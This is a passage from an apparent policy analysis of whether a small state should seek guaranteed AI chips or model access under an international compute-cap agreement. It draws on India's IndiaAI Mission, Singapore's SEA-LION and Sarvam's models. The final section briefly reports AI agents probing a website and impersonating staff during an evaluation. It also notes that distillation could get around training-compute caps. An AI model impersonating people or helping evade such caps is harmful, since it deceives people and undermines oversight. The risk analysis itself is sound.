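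If Orvania wants chips mainly to have a national model close to the best available, a compute guarantee is therefore worth much more under a low cap. Under a high cap, the licensed models would be far ahead of anything it could train, and access to them would be worth more. If the agreement also set a lower limit for unlicensed developers, extra chips would not let Orvania close the gap above that limit.

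### An exchange rate between chips and tokens

Orvania's negotiators may have to compare an offer of chips with an offer of model use. At 20% utilisation, one H100 produces about 3.6 million tokens an hour from a model with 100 billion active parameters, so 1,000 H100s would produce about 31.5 trillion tokens in a year. A licensed developer's offer of that many tokens would match the chips in output, but this comparison leaves out most of what Orvania would be getting.

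It leaves out, for example, how good the tokens are. Smaller models use less compute per token, so a developer could meet a quota with little compute by supplying a small one. Companies often keep the sizes of their closed models secret, so Orvania might not be able to check. It would do better to measure results on tasks it chose itself. Suppose a licensed model answers 80% of a set of tax questions correctly, using 2,000 tokens on each, and a national model answers 40% correctly, using 1,000. Both use 2,500 tokens per correct answer. The tax office would still prefer the licensed model, because someone has to find and correct the wrong answers.

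The comparison should also include the compute needed for training. A licensed developer has already trained its model, whereas Orvania would have to use some of its chip-hours to train one. If Orvania spent 90 days of the year training its 35-billion-parameter model and ran it for the other 275, it would produce about 68 trillion tokens, more than twice the developer's offer, because the model is smaller. Whether this is better for Orvania depends on how many of its tasks the smaller model can handle. If Orvania kept the same model the following year, it could run it for all 365 days and produce about 90 trillion tokens, though the model would be a year older.

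Tokens are also a poor unit for comparing languages. Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, often break words of less common languages into more pieces. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared four tokenizers on 55 languages and chose one partly because its token counts varied least between languages. If a licensed model needs twice as many tokens for a sentence in Orvanian as for the same sentence in English, the quota covers half as much text in Orvanian. An allowance measured in pages of Orvanian text would avoid the problem.

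A fair rate would have to settle several more practical matters:

- Whether the tokens a model reads count the same as those it writes. Reading is usually cheaper, because the model can process a whole passage at once.
- How many requests Orvania can make at busy times, and whether it can save unused tokens for later.
- Whether the quota moves to each new model. Chips lose value as faster ones appear, but a quota tied to an old model does too.
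- Who pays to run the chips. If each draws as much power as the Swiss team assumed, 1,000 of them on Orvanian soil would use about 5 gigawatt-hours a year, before cooling. A developer includes these costs in the price of its tokens.

Chips are also more flexible. Orvania could use them to train a medical model one month and forecast floods the next, while a token quota would limit it to what the licensed model can do. The value of this flexibility depends on whether Orvania has other work for the chips and people who can do it.

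## Checking whether a state can use what it is given

Absorptive capacity is a state's ability to turn chips or model access into useful work. Orvania might correctly calculate that 1,000 H100s could train a useful national model but still get nothing from them because no one there can keep a large training job running.

Dennis and colleagues make the same point about sharing any one resource without the others. Stauffacher writes that donated hardware "achieves nothing without power, connectivity, and engineers to run it". He wants development banks to finance all of these as one package.

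### A readiness checklist

The two guarantees make different demands on a state. The last column lists evidence that a negotiator can ask for before signing.

| Item | What model access needs | What training needs | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Enough for offices, phones and network equipment | Roughly a megawatt day and night for 1,000 chips, plus cooling | A grid connection with a date |
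| Connectivity | A reliable connection wherever people will use the model | A very fast network between the chips, and a good link for moving data in | Outage records for the sites concerned |
| Engineers | Programmers who can build a service on an API and test it | People who have kept a job running on hundreds of chips for weeks | Names, and the runs they worked on |
| Data | Current records the model can consult, and test questions in the national language | Trillions of tokens of clean, lawful text, or far less for adaptation | A sample that an engineer has tried to use |
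| Budget | A bill that rises with use | Power, staff, repairs and replacement chips, whether or not anyone uses them | A budget line for at least five years |

If the guarantee is for cloud hours, the operator handles power and cooling. A state that will host the chips on its own soil should start with the electrical equipment, which may take longer to arrive than the chips. American buyers of high-power transformers waited 24 to 30 months before 2020 and now wait up to five years, according to The Core, an Indian business news site. It says India is in the same global queue. A site for 1,000 chips needs smaller equipment, so Orvania might wait less. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) credits the Gulf states' multi-gigawatt data centres to planning power, land and government demand together from the start. It expects all of Africa to have about as much data-centre capacity in 2030 as one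 large American AI campus.

Orvania may already have a score in an international AI index, but that can't replace the checklist. An index adds up a country's strengths, so a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. In a training run, plentiful engineers can't make up for missing electricity. India ranked third in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy report of November 2025, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), but it has had great difficulty getting people to use its subsidised chips.

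### India's idle chips

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.1 billion over five years, 44% of it for compute. Private cloud companies bid to supply most of the chips. The state usually pays 40% of the user's bill, but Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that it pays the whole bill for teams training foundation models, which are general models that others can build on.

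The prices are low. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that after three rounds of bidding, the average winning bid was about 115 rupees ($1.20) per chip-hour, and about 140 rupees ($1.50) for an H100. With 40% off, a user would pay about 90 cents an hour for an H100. The government usually advertises a price of 65 rupees (about 70 cents), but veda.ng, a personal website with an analysis of the programme's accounts, suggests that this figure applies only to less powerful chips.

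The supply grew from 38,000 chips in December 2025 to more than 45,000 in June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Use has not kept up. The most detailed count comes from a letter that IndiaAI reportedly sent to its suppliers, which veda.ng quotes from the Economic Times:

- Suppliers had committed 33,099 chips.
- IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, or 38%.
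- Users were actually running 7,418, or 22%.

Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also put use at a fifth in March. Financial Express cites a late-October report by the research firm Rhodium Group that nearly 80% of the chips sit unused. All three figures may come from the same letter, so they should not count as separate measurements. Outlook Respawn (2026) mentions installation delays at two suppliers, so some of the committed chips may not have been running yet.

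India has many engineers, so a shortage of them cannot be the only cause. Telecom Live blames slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Outlook Respawn adds eligibility rules, uncertain renewals and a seven-day limit on leases for some fine-tuning work. Rhodium puts more weight on weak demand. India's large IT companies prefer global cloud providers, few of its start-ups train models, and most of the AI products Indians use run on foreign servers. Its AI start-ups raised only $1.3 billion last year, or 0.6% of the world's private equity and venture funding.

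A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake" of chips in India. But later that month, *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) described start-ups waiting three to four months for chips. The payments company Juspay said it could not get enough. Both accounts can be true if the companies that need chips don't qualify for the subsidised ones or can't rely on keeping them long enough. Orvania's checklist therefore needs a sixth item: users who can pay their share, and an office that can assign them chips quickly.

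The government has responded by shifting some of the risk from its suppliers to itself. For the next 10,000 chips, it will buy five years of chip time in advance and hand it out as people apply. If it buys every hour at the earlier average price, this will cost about $530 million, more than the Mission's original budget for compute. Users would pay some of this back, but only for the hours they use.

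Even spending the money has been slow. IndiaAI had received about $42 million by February 2026, under 4% of its five-year budget, according to an answer to parliament reported by veda.ng.

The programme has still produced results. By August the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised compute, and Sarvam AI had trained models with 30 and 105 billion parameters. Sarvam reportedly had access to 4,096 H100s for six months, so one capable team can account for a large share of a national programme's compute use.

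### What idle hours cost

The share of its rated capacity that a cluster delivers is the share of hours its chips are running jobs multiplied by their utilisation during those jobs. A cluster that runs jobs 25% of the time, at the Swiss utilisation rate of 21%, delivers about 5% of its rated capacity.

Suppose Orvania buys 1,000 H100s for $31 million and replaces them after five years, which comes to $6.2 million a year. If electricity, cooling, the building, the network, repairs and staff cost another $3.8 million a year, the total is $10 million. That total hardly changes with use, because leaving chips idle saves only some of the electricity.

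> cost per useful chip-hour = yearly cost ÷ (chips × 8,760 hours × share of hours in use)

| | In use 80% of the time | In use 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Useful chip-hours a year | 7.0 million | 2.2 million |
| Cost per useful hour if Orvania buys the chips | $1.43 | $4.57 |
| Cost per useful hour if the chips are free | $0.54 | $1.74 |

At the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, owning the chips is cheaper than renting only if Orvania keeps them busy at least 57% of the time. The last row matters more for a guarantee, which might supply the chips for free. If the cluster were idle three-quarters of the time, each useful hour on a free chip would cost almost as much as renting one. The chips would also need replacing after five years, and unless the guarantee covers that, Orvania would have to find another $31 million or go back to having no chips.

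### Compute in Africa

Cassava Technologies, a private company, is building data centres where customers can rent Nvidia chips, which it calls AI factories. It planned to have the first one running in South Africa by June 2025, followed by Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to NTU (2025). TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists a Cassava system in Cape Town, installed in 2026, in 36th place. Its core count implies just under 2,000 H200 chips if each server holds the usual eight, which would be about twice Orvania's allotment.

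There seems to be no public figure for how much of this system is in use. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Bringing AI to Africa* (2025) found little evidence of AI workloads in data centres anywhere on the continent, and called the project a bet on pent-up demand. Some of the demand will come from donors. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Cassava Technologies and Rockefeller Foundation Expand Access to Artificial Intelligence Computing* (2025) announced compute for several of the foundation's grantees, who work in eight countries from Ethiopia to Zimbabwe. They can use a large cluster without having to power or staff one. For a small state, a share in a regional facility like this may be more realistic than one of its own, and other users can fill the hours the state doesn't need.

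ITWeb reports that Cassava also sells its customers access to foreign models, namely Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. At the same event, a director of the consultancy Accenture said that the long-term value did not lie in raw compute, though Accenture earns its money from the services built on top of it.

### Access has barriers too

An access guarantee avoids most of these costs, but a state can also fail to use it. A third of the world's people are offline, and they live disproportionately in the poorest countries. Dennis and colleagues cite 2023 figures showing that 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online, and a study of the region in which 47% of city dwellers but only 12% of rural people had access. If 40% of Orvanians were online, a public chatbot could reach at most 20 million of them directly. The government would have to reach the rest through clinics, schools and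 local offices whose staff use the model on their behalf.

Price is a barrier for governments as well as individuals. At the $20 a month that ChatGPT Plus cost in January 2025, subscriptions for 50,000 Orvanian officials would cost $12 million a year, more than running the 1,000-chip cluster. A fixed price might not protect Orvania either, because a provider can reduce the usage it covers. Juspay's chief operating officer, Sheetal Lalwani, told reporters in October 2026 that usage allowances in such plans had already fallen to a fifth of their peak. Juspay does about 95% of its AI-assisted coding with open models on chips it controls, so that its costs don't rise with use. That approach suits a company with heavy demand and good engineers much better than a ministry that has neither.

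Ministries also need people who can choose a task, connect the model to their records and notice when its answers are wrong. Indian government bodies have shown some interest in this work, running 78 of the 190 compute projects approved by March 2026, more than any other group, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. But by August the IndiaAI Mission's hackathons and innovation challenges had led to 62 prototypes but only 20 systems in use across public institutions. Stauffacher points out that many developing countries also lack basic data-protection rules, and without them an official may not know which files a model is allowed to access.

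### Waiting until ready, or learning by training

Some people conclude that a state should take access now and ask for chips once it is ready. India's idle chips are their best evidence. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) also argues that compute is the one input that gets cheaper without public money, and that chips a state buys today will be outdated within a few years. He would rather India spend on data in its many languages, which he says no foreign company will collect for it. India's AI mission allocates about 2% of its budget to its datasets platform.

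But Sahdev's argument depends on an open market for chips. If an agreement also limited chip production, as the MIRI draft would allow, prices might stop falling, and a state that had waited might find no chips to buy.

The opposing view is that people learn to train models only by training them, so a state that waits until it is ready will never become ready. The Swiss team, for instance, found many of its problems only when it ran thousands of chips together. Stauffacher reports that universities in developing countries often lack the compute to teach modern methods, and that higher salaries abroad draw away their best researchers. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

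The evidence on emigration supports both sides to some extent. Chips might keep some researchers if they leave because they have nothing to work with at home, but if they leave for the salaries, Orvania could spend years training engineers for foreign companies. The Indian figure predates the IndiaAI Mission, so it can't show whether cheap compute makes a difference. Stauffacher would combine guaranteed compute with research grants that people can hold at institutions in their own country, so that staying is viable.

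Sarvam is another ambiguous case. After training its own models with public support, it announced that it would also run open-weight models, several of them Chinese, for customers. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan take this as a sign that India has backed a few companies without building the industry around them. It could also mean that training models gave Sarvam the skills to run foreign ones in India, which would make the country less dependent on foreign providers.

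The evidence against a large early allotment is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that a state should have no chips. A team can learn to train models with far fewer chips than a national model requires. At the Swiss rate, 100 chips could train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 9 trillion tokens in 90 days, and the team would run into some of the same failures as in a larger training run. Orvania could take broad access for its ministries and a 100-chip cluster for its universities, then ask for more chips once it had kept those in use well over half the time.

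## Deciding whether to adapt a foreign model or train a national one

One of Orvania's best reasons to ask for chips is that the leading models handle its language poorly. But people who complain that a foreign model doesn't fit their country may mean that it writes bad Orvanian, that it writes good Orvanian but is wrong about Orvanian law, or that it gets both right but still gives advice most Orvanians find rude or immoral. These problems have different remedies, most of which cost far less than training a national model.

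### Measuring how well a model fits

Competence in a language is the easiest of the three to test. AI Singapore, a programme funded by Singapore's government, maintains SEA-HELM, a set of tests in which models translate, summarise, hold conversations and follow instructions in Southeast Asian languages. According to the documentation for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, a model that follows an instruction correctly but replies in the wrong language fails that item. For conversations, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B judges whether the tested model's reply is better than one of its own. Using a model as the judge costs little, but a judge with weak Burmese may miss mistakes in Burmese.

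A government should ask for a model's score in its own language, because an average across languages can hide a complete failure in one of them. *SEA-LION* is AI Singapore's family of language models, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports results for two of the newest. In one group of tasks, the smaller model scored 66 in Indonesian and 0 in Burmese, while the larger scored 78 in Indonesian and 43 in Burmese.

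Testing knowledge of local facts and law requires different questions, usually taken from school exams, professional tests or local customs. The best models now do very well on large, well-documented cultures. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 97% on Japanese heritage and 95% on Japanese history in a benchmark called JMMMU-Pro. Smaller countries have fewer tests, and tests of law are harder to find than tests of culture. OpenThai's *Thai AI Leaderboard* includes legal tasks, but OpenThai builds some of the models it ranks and describes the result as a self-evaluation.

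Scores can also differ widely between tasks within one language. On FilBench, a benchmark for Philippine languages, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 80 for reading comprehension, 73 for cultural knowledge and 55 for generating text. That version dates from August 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but a ministry that wants a model to write letters should still look at scores for generating text.

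*SEA-NLI* (2026) helps separate language from knowledge. It tests, in both local languages and English, whether models can tell if one statement about a Southeast Asian culture follows from another. In one set of results, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 86.6 in the local languages and 88.9 in English, while AI Singapore's adapted version scored 89.0 and 88.8. Further training on regional text closed the gap between the languages but added nothing in English, so the original model probably already had most of the knowledge but was worse at using it in the local languages. AI Singapore adapted Google's Gemma 3 with more text, but that version gained only 0.3 points in the local languages.

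Agreement with local norms is the hardest to measure. One method is to ask a model the questions from a national values survey and compare its answers with the population's. But a model's answers can change with the wording, and where citizens disagree, there is no single right answer to compare them with. Even ordinary safety tests involve judgements that people dispute. In slides explaining SEA-HELM, AI Singapore (2025) gives "lets fight against #love #peace" as an example of a post that models should label as hate, and counts the labels "clean" and "abusive" as wrong, though many people would choose one of those. Before Orvania accepts a score for norms, it should find out who decided which answers were correct.

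### From instructions to a new model

The cheapest way to adapt a model is to add text to each request without changing the model's weights. A ministry can write standing instructions, for example to use polite forms and official terms, and the software adds them to every request. It can also use retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the user's question. If parliament changes the tax law, officials replace a document and the next answer can use the new rule. Both methods work through an API, but they don't make a model more fluent and can't reliably override its refusals. Retrieval also gives the model more text to process with every request.

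Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it on examples of good answers. It works well for tone, format and the habit of replying in the user's language, but it is an unreliable way to add a large body of facts. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning the third version of AI Singapore's models on about 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers. Fine-tuning and related steps took 1,024 H100-hours for one model and 1,350 for another, or about five and seven days on eight chips. At $2 per H100-hour, each would cost less than $3,000.

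A related method, training on pairs of better and worse answers, is probably the most direct way to change a model's norms. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, the Singapore team made some of its pairs by rewriting good answers to make them worse. Orvania could instead ask panels of its citizens to choose between answers. A licensed developer could offer both kinds of fine-tuning as a service and keep the weights.

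Continued pre-training goes further by resuming the original next-word training on a large amount of new text. This can improve a model's grammar and add knowledge that the original developer left out, but it can also damage skills the model already had (catastrophic forgetting). Ng and colleagues ran small trials of 10 billion tokens each before settling on a mixture of 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code. The English and code helped preserve general skills, but the models still became worse at following instructions, and the team had to restore that ability by fine-tuning the models and merging the weights of several versions.

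Training from scratch lets a state choose everything about the model, including the training text, the design and the tokeniser. But the state also has to pay for the training that gives the model all its general knowledge, which an adapted model already has from its original developer.

### One question in English and Tamil

A tokeniser can make the same question much more expensive in one language than in another. The English question "Where is the hospital?" takes about five tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. In Tamil, an official language of Singapore that is also widely spoken in India, the question is:

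> மருத்துவமனை எங்கே?

A tokeniser that has both Tamil words in its vocabulary encodes the question in three tokens. One that has no Tamil has to use bytes, the small units in which computers store text. Each Tamil letter or vowel sign takes three bytes, which brings the question to 50 tokens. If the provider charges by the token, a Tamil speaker pays ten times as much as an English speaker to ask it. The model's reply is also slower, because the model generates one token at a time, and less Tamil fits into the limited amount of text it can process at once. Most real tokenisers fall between these extremes.

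A customer with only API access can't fix this. A state with the weights can add common words and word parts from its language to the vocabulary, but the model then needs continued pre-training to learn to use the new tokens. A bigger vocabulary also adds parameters. If a model stores 4,096 numbers for each token, as is common for small models, a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens takes up about a billion parameters. Google DeepMind describes replacing the whole tokeniser as a more complex option that requires a complete pre-training run.

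AI Singapore's cheaper solution was to choose a foreign model whose tokeniser already suited the region. William Tjhi, its head of AI, gave the tokeniser's fit as a reason for adopting Gemma 2, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. The team later tested Gemma 3's tokeniser on Southeast Asian text and left it unchanged.

### Why Singapore stopped training from scratch

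Singapore launched a S$70 million ($52 million) language model programme in December 2023. Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained* reports that AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, from scratch on a trillion tokens. Training the larger one took 26 days on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Southeast Asian content made up 13% of the training text, compared with 0.5% for Meta's Llama 2. The tokeniser had a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama 2's.

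AI Singapore considered fine-tuning Llama 2 instead of training its own model, SEA-LION. It chose not to because Meta had not disclosed the sources of Llama 2's training data, and AI Singapore wanted companies to be able to use SEA-LION without worrying about copyright. It therefore trained SEA-LION only on material that was not under copyright, although Leslie Teo, who leads its AI products, acknowledged that copyrighted text could have produced a better model.

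In its second phase, AI Singapore switched to continued pre-training on the best open models. SCB 10X's *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products* (2025) summarises Teo's explanation: the first phase was meant to prove that local data made a difference, and the team then switched because continued pre-training cost less and helped retain general skills. The table applies the earlier training formula to several versions. The token counts for the fourth version come from *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a competing model.

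| SEA-LION version | Starting model | New training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 7B | None | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² |
| 3, 8B | Meta's Llama 3.1 | 200 billion | 1.0 × 10²² |
| 3, 9B | Google's Gemma 2 | 200 billion | 1.1 × 10²² |
| 4, 27B | Google's Gemma 3 | 500 billion | 8.1 × 10²² |
| 4, 32B | Alibaba's Qwen3 | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10²² |

The third version is the best documented. Continued pre-training used eight Amazon servers, with 64 H100s in total, for six days on the Llama model and ten on the Gemma model. Including fine-tuning, the Gemma version took about 16,700 chip-hours, which would cost about $33,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That estimate leaves out salaries, data preparation and failed experiments.

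The results were good for the price. On SEA-HELM, the Llama version rose from 41 to 62 and the Gemma version from 55 to 69, and both also improved on the team's English tests. The Llama version gained most in Tamil, where its score on the main language tasks rose from 15 to 44. But the comparison covered only Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The models also supported languages such as Lao and Khmer, but Ng and colleagues had no proper benchmarks for these and so could not measure whether the models had improved in them. Orvania may have to write its own tests to tell whether adaptation has worked.

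AI Singapore chose Gemma 3 for version 4 partly because it could handle images, long documents and calls to other software. Google DeepMind reports that the result ranked fourth of 55 models on SEA-HELM and could run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. (Google made the starting model and supplied the training infrastructure, so it has an interest in the project's success.)

The Qwen version followed in November 2025. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba gave AI Singapore technical support and had trained the original model on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Singapore's 100 billion tokens added less than 0.3% to that total. Computer Weekly quotes Teo on the partnership's aim of "open, affordable and locally relevant" AI. That aim explains the appeal of an open model better than the choice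 of Alibaba.

AI Singapore was diversifying its suppliers, although TechNode's headline suggests a complete switch. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus. In May 2026, the team released version 4.5, based on newer Qwen and Gemma models. For the larger of its two models, the team used distillation, training it to imitate a bigger Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Version 4.8 uses Nvidia's Nemotron models. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told a conference that SEA-LION was "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards" and presented it as a base for regional applications (*Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*).

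### Why Sarvam went the other way

Sarvam AI, the Indian company that trained models on subsidised chips, started with adaptation. It built the 23.6-billion-parameter Sarvam M on Mistral Small, a French open model. In 2026, it released two models it had trained from scratch. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says the smaller one trained on 16 trillion tokens and the larger on 12 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, with about 2.4 and 10 billion active parameters.

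Pre-training took about 2.3 × 10²³ operations for the smaller model and 7.2 × 10²³ for the larger, according to the formula. Either model would fit under the 10²⁴ cap in the two draft treaties, as long as later training didn't push it over. Orvania's 1,000 H100s could supply the compute for the larger run in 40 days at the Swiss rate of utilisation.

This makes a national model look easier than it is. At the same utilisation, the 4,096 H100s that Sarvam reportedly had for six months could have supplied about 14 times the compute of both runs. Some of the difference may arise because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently, and Sarvam also describes experiments, large-scale generation of synthetic text and a long stage of reinforcement learning. Orvania's 1,000 chips would take two years to supply as many chip-hours. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $36 million.

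In Sarvam's own tests, the larger model scored close to several 2025 models from frontier developers, though not their most capable ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 79%, compared with 75% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and 83% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it scored 45%, compared with 67% for Claude.

Independent results were less favorable. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model 18 on its general index in April, behind open models of similar size such as gpt-oss-120B (33) and China's GLM-4.5-Air (23). Sarvam's own table shows its model beating GLM-4.5-Air on nearly every test they shared. On a hard test of command-line work, Artificial Analysis found that Sarvam's model solved 1.5% of tasks and GLM-4.5-Air solved 20.5%. Sarvam's model did better than GLM-4.5-Air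 on some other tasks that involve using tools over many steps. However, it tended to give a false answer when it should have declined, a serious weakness in a model for a tax office or clinic.

These tests measure little of the models' ability in Indian languages, which were a large part of why Sarvam trained the models. To test these languages, the company wrote 110 prompts in English and translated them into 22 languages, each in both its native script and the Latin letters people often use in messages. Google's Gemini 3 compared the answers, and the larger Sarvam model won 90% of comparisons on average. That is a strong result for fluency, but Sarvam designed the test, and prompts translated from English can't test much knowledge of local law or customs. India would learn more from a test that someone else wrote in the original languages.

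Training from scratch also let Sarvam build a tokeniser for all 22 languages and prepare safety examples based on risks specific to India. Sarvam says the tokeniser is especially efficient for smaller languages such as Santali and Manipuri. It claims that the tokeniser and faster software for running the model can together give up to a tenfold advantage on Indian text. If public services see a similar gain, the savings could cover part of the training cost.

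### Comparing adapted and national models

A fair comparison would involve two models of the same size, one trained from scratch and one adapted from a foreign base, built at about the same time with the same new data and budget. The comparisons from these two programmes fall well short of that.

In an early demonstration, AI Singapore asked three models, in Thai, to explain in Indonesian what ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, was. Computer Weekly reports that SEA-LION, which was trained from scratch, answered correctly. Llama 2 didn't recognise the name, and a model that Alibaba had adapted from Llama 2 wrongly listed Venezuela as a member. This favours training from scratch, but it is only one question, chosen for a demonstration.

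Sarvam offers a slightly better comparison. On the Artificial Analysis index, its Mistral-based model scored 8 and its later 30-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, scored 12. The later model also used newer methods and far more of Sarvam's own compute, so we can't tell how much of the four-point gain came from training from scratch. By then Mistral had released Small 4, which scored 27 and was much larger than the model Sarvam had adapted. Adapting Small 4 might have given Sarvam a better general model than either of these.

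A model's age may matter more than its origin. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) found that open models built or adapted for Arabic did worse than general multilingual ones, the best of which was a large Qwen model. But it suggested that the gap might be explained by age, since the newest of the specialised families was more than a year old. If a state trains or adapts a model only once, ordinary foreign models will soon overtake it, even in the state's own language.

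Stauffacher claims that adaptation delivers most of the value at a fraction of the cost, but he gives no figures. SEA-LION strongly supports the claim about cost. By the formula, even the 500-billion-token Gemma version would take about 107,000 chip-hours at the Swiss rate, or $214,000, less than 1% of the price of Sarvam's chip time. The claim about value is also plausible, mainly because the foreign developer has already paid for most of what makes the model useful, but it holds only if a good open model exists and its developer's choices are acceptable.

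Some of those choices are hard to undo. An adapted model inherits the effects of training data that the state may never see. AI Singapore originally wanted to avoid this uncertainty, but accepted it when it moved to foreign base models. Building on Apertus largely solves this problem because its makers disclosed their data. Refusals can also carry over. The last step for the Llama version of SEA-LION merged the new weights with Meta's instruction-tuned model, which helped preserve that model's skills but probably also restored some of its other behavior. Fine-tuning can change refusals, but the state then becomes responsible for making the model safe. AI Singapore warns that it has not aligned SEA-LION version 4.5 for safety and leaves this to users.

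Licences can limit adaptation too. Google's terms for Gemma 3 extend to models derived from it, whereas AI Singapore could release its Qwen-based version 4.5 under the permissive MIT licence. Orvania's lawyers should read the licence before its engineers choose a model.

National training gives a state more control over all of this, but people may prefer a foreign chatbot. Sarvam has put its larger model into a public assistant called Indus, but most of the AI products that Indians use still run on foreign servers. People may adopt AI more readily when they trust it to understand their culture, as Teo argues, but the model also has to be good at the task. A national model has a better chance in a service such as a telephone helpline, where the government chooses the model and callers care only whether it solves their problem.

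### Matching the guarantee to the need

Orvania should begin by testing the licensed models on real tasks. Its teachers can judge the language, its lawyers can check the answers about law, and panels from different regions can say which replies they find acceptable. The results would tell it which of these needs apply:

| What Orvania wants | Is API access enough? | If not, what it needs |
|---|---|---|
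| Answers based on current law | Usually, with retrieval | Better search, or a model that reads Orvanian well |
| Polite forms and official terms | Usually, with instructions or a fine-tuning service | Weights and a few chips |
| Much better grammar | Only if the developer does the training | Weights and a modest cluster |
| Cheaper tokens for Orvanian text | Only if the developer changes the tokeniser or the price | Weights and continued pre-training |
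| Different refusals | Only within the developer's rules | Weights, a suitable licence and safety staff |
| Full knowledge of the training data | Only if the developer discloses it | An open model with documented data, or training from scratch |

Model weights and a small amount of compute would meet most of these needs. At the Swiss rate, a 100-chip cluster could repeat the continued pre-training of the Qwen version of SEA-LION in about 11 days and that of the larger Gemma version in about 45 days. The case for an allotment big enough to train a national model is strongest if Orvania insists on controlling the training data from the start or cannot find an open model with a workable tokeniser and licence. A government that puts self-determination first may reasonably pay to train its own model even when adapting a foreign one would give its citizens a better service.

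The terms of the cap could still rule out adapting a foreign model. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models would allow the 27-billion-parameter Gemma version, but training a 35-billion-parameter model on the same 500 billion tokens would exceed it. Under the 2023 treaty draft, Orvania couldn't legally possess Qwen3-32B, because Alibaba used about 7 × 10²⁴ operations to train it.

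Orvania should also ask for the right to new weights as licensed developers release better models. AI Singapore has used models from at least four companies, and each change let it start from a stronger base. A guarantee that covered only the weights available at signing would have limited it to the best model released by then.

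## Judging which guarantee spreads dangerous capabilities

Before agreeing to either guarantee, the other parties will ask whether it could help someone build or misuse a dangerous model. Chips and model access spread dangerous capabilities in different ways, and which is riskier depends mostly on how high the cap is. The answer can change within a few years as training becomes more efficient.

### How each guarantee could lead to harm

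A compute guarantee creates more developers, and a new team with few safety staff may miss a dangerous capability in its own model. Dennis and colleagues also report a concern that stronger competition would push developers to cut back on testing so they could release products sooner.

Every developer also holds weights that someone could steal. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Thieves would gain little by stealing a national model far behind the frontier. The guaranteed chips are a bigger worry, because a state could use them for a training run the cap forbids or to run a stolen frontier model. Orvania's 1,000 H100s would need decades to train a frontier model but could run a stolen copy immediately.

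An access guarantee gives frontier models more users, some of whom may want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A government may use a model to spy on its own citizens, and other users may do harm by accident. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) probed its website and impersonated staff during an outside company's safety evaluation, though they reached no private data. A developer that hosts its own model can refuse requests and close accounts, but its safeguards can fail.

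Refusing access has risks too. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its cybersecurity model Mythos only to selected companies, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar. Leicht notes in *Cut Off* that all of these companies were American. A state in Orvania's position would have had to wait while others fixed their software.

The other risk of access is distillation, the technique AI Singapore used to make one model imitate another. A state would need only a licensed model's answers to do this, and it can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from with 3% of the training compute. A state with access to a licensed model could therefore get much closer to the frontier without exceeding a limit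 on training compute. A quota that matched the output of Orvania's chips would be 31.5 trillion tokens a year, about twice the amount of text in Apertus's training data. Answers to routine tax questions would be poor training material, but a team that chose its questions carefully might need only a small part of the quota.

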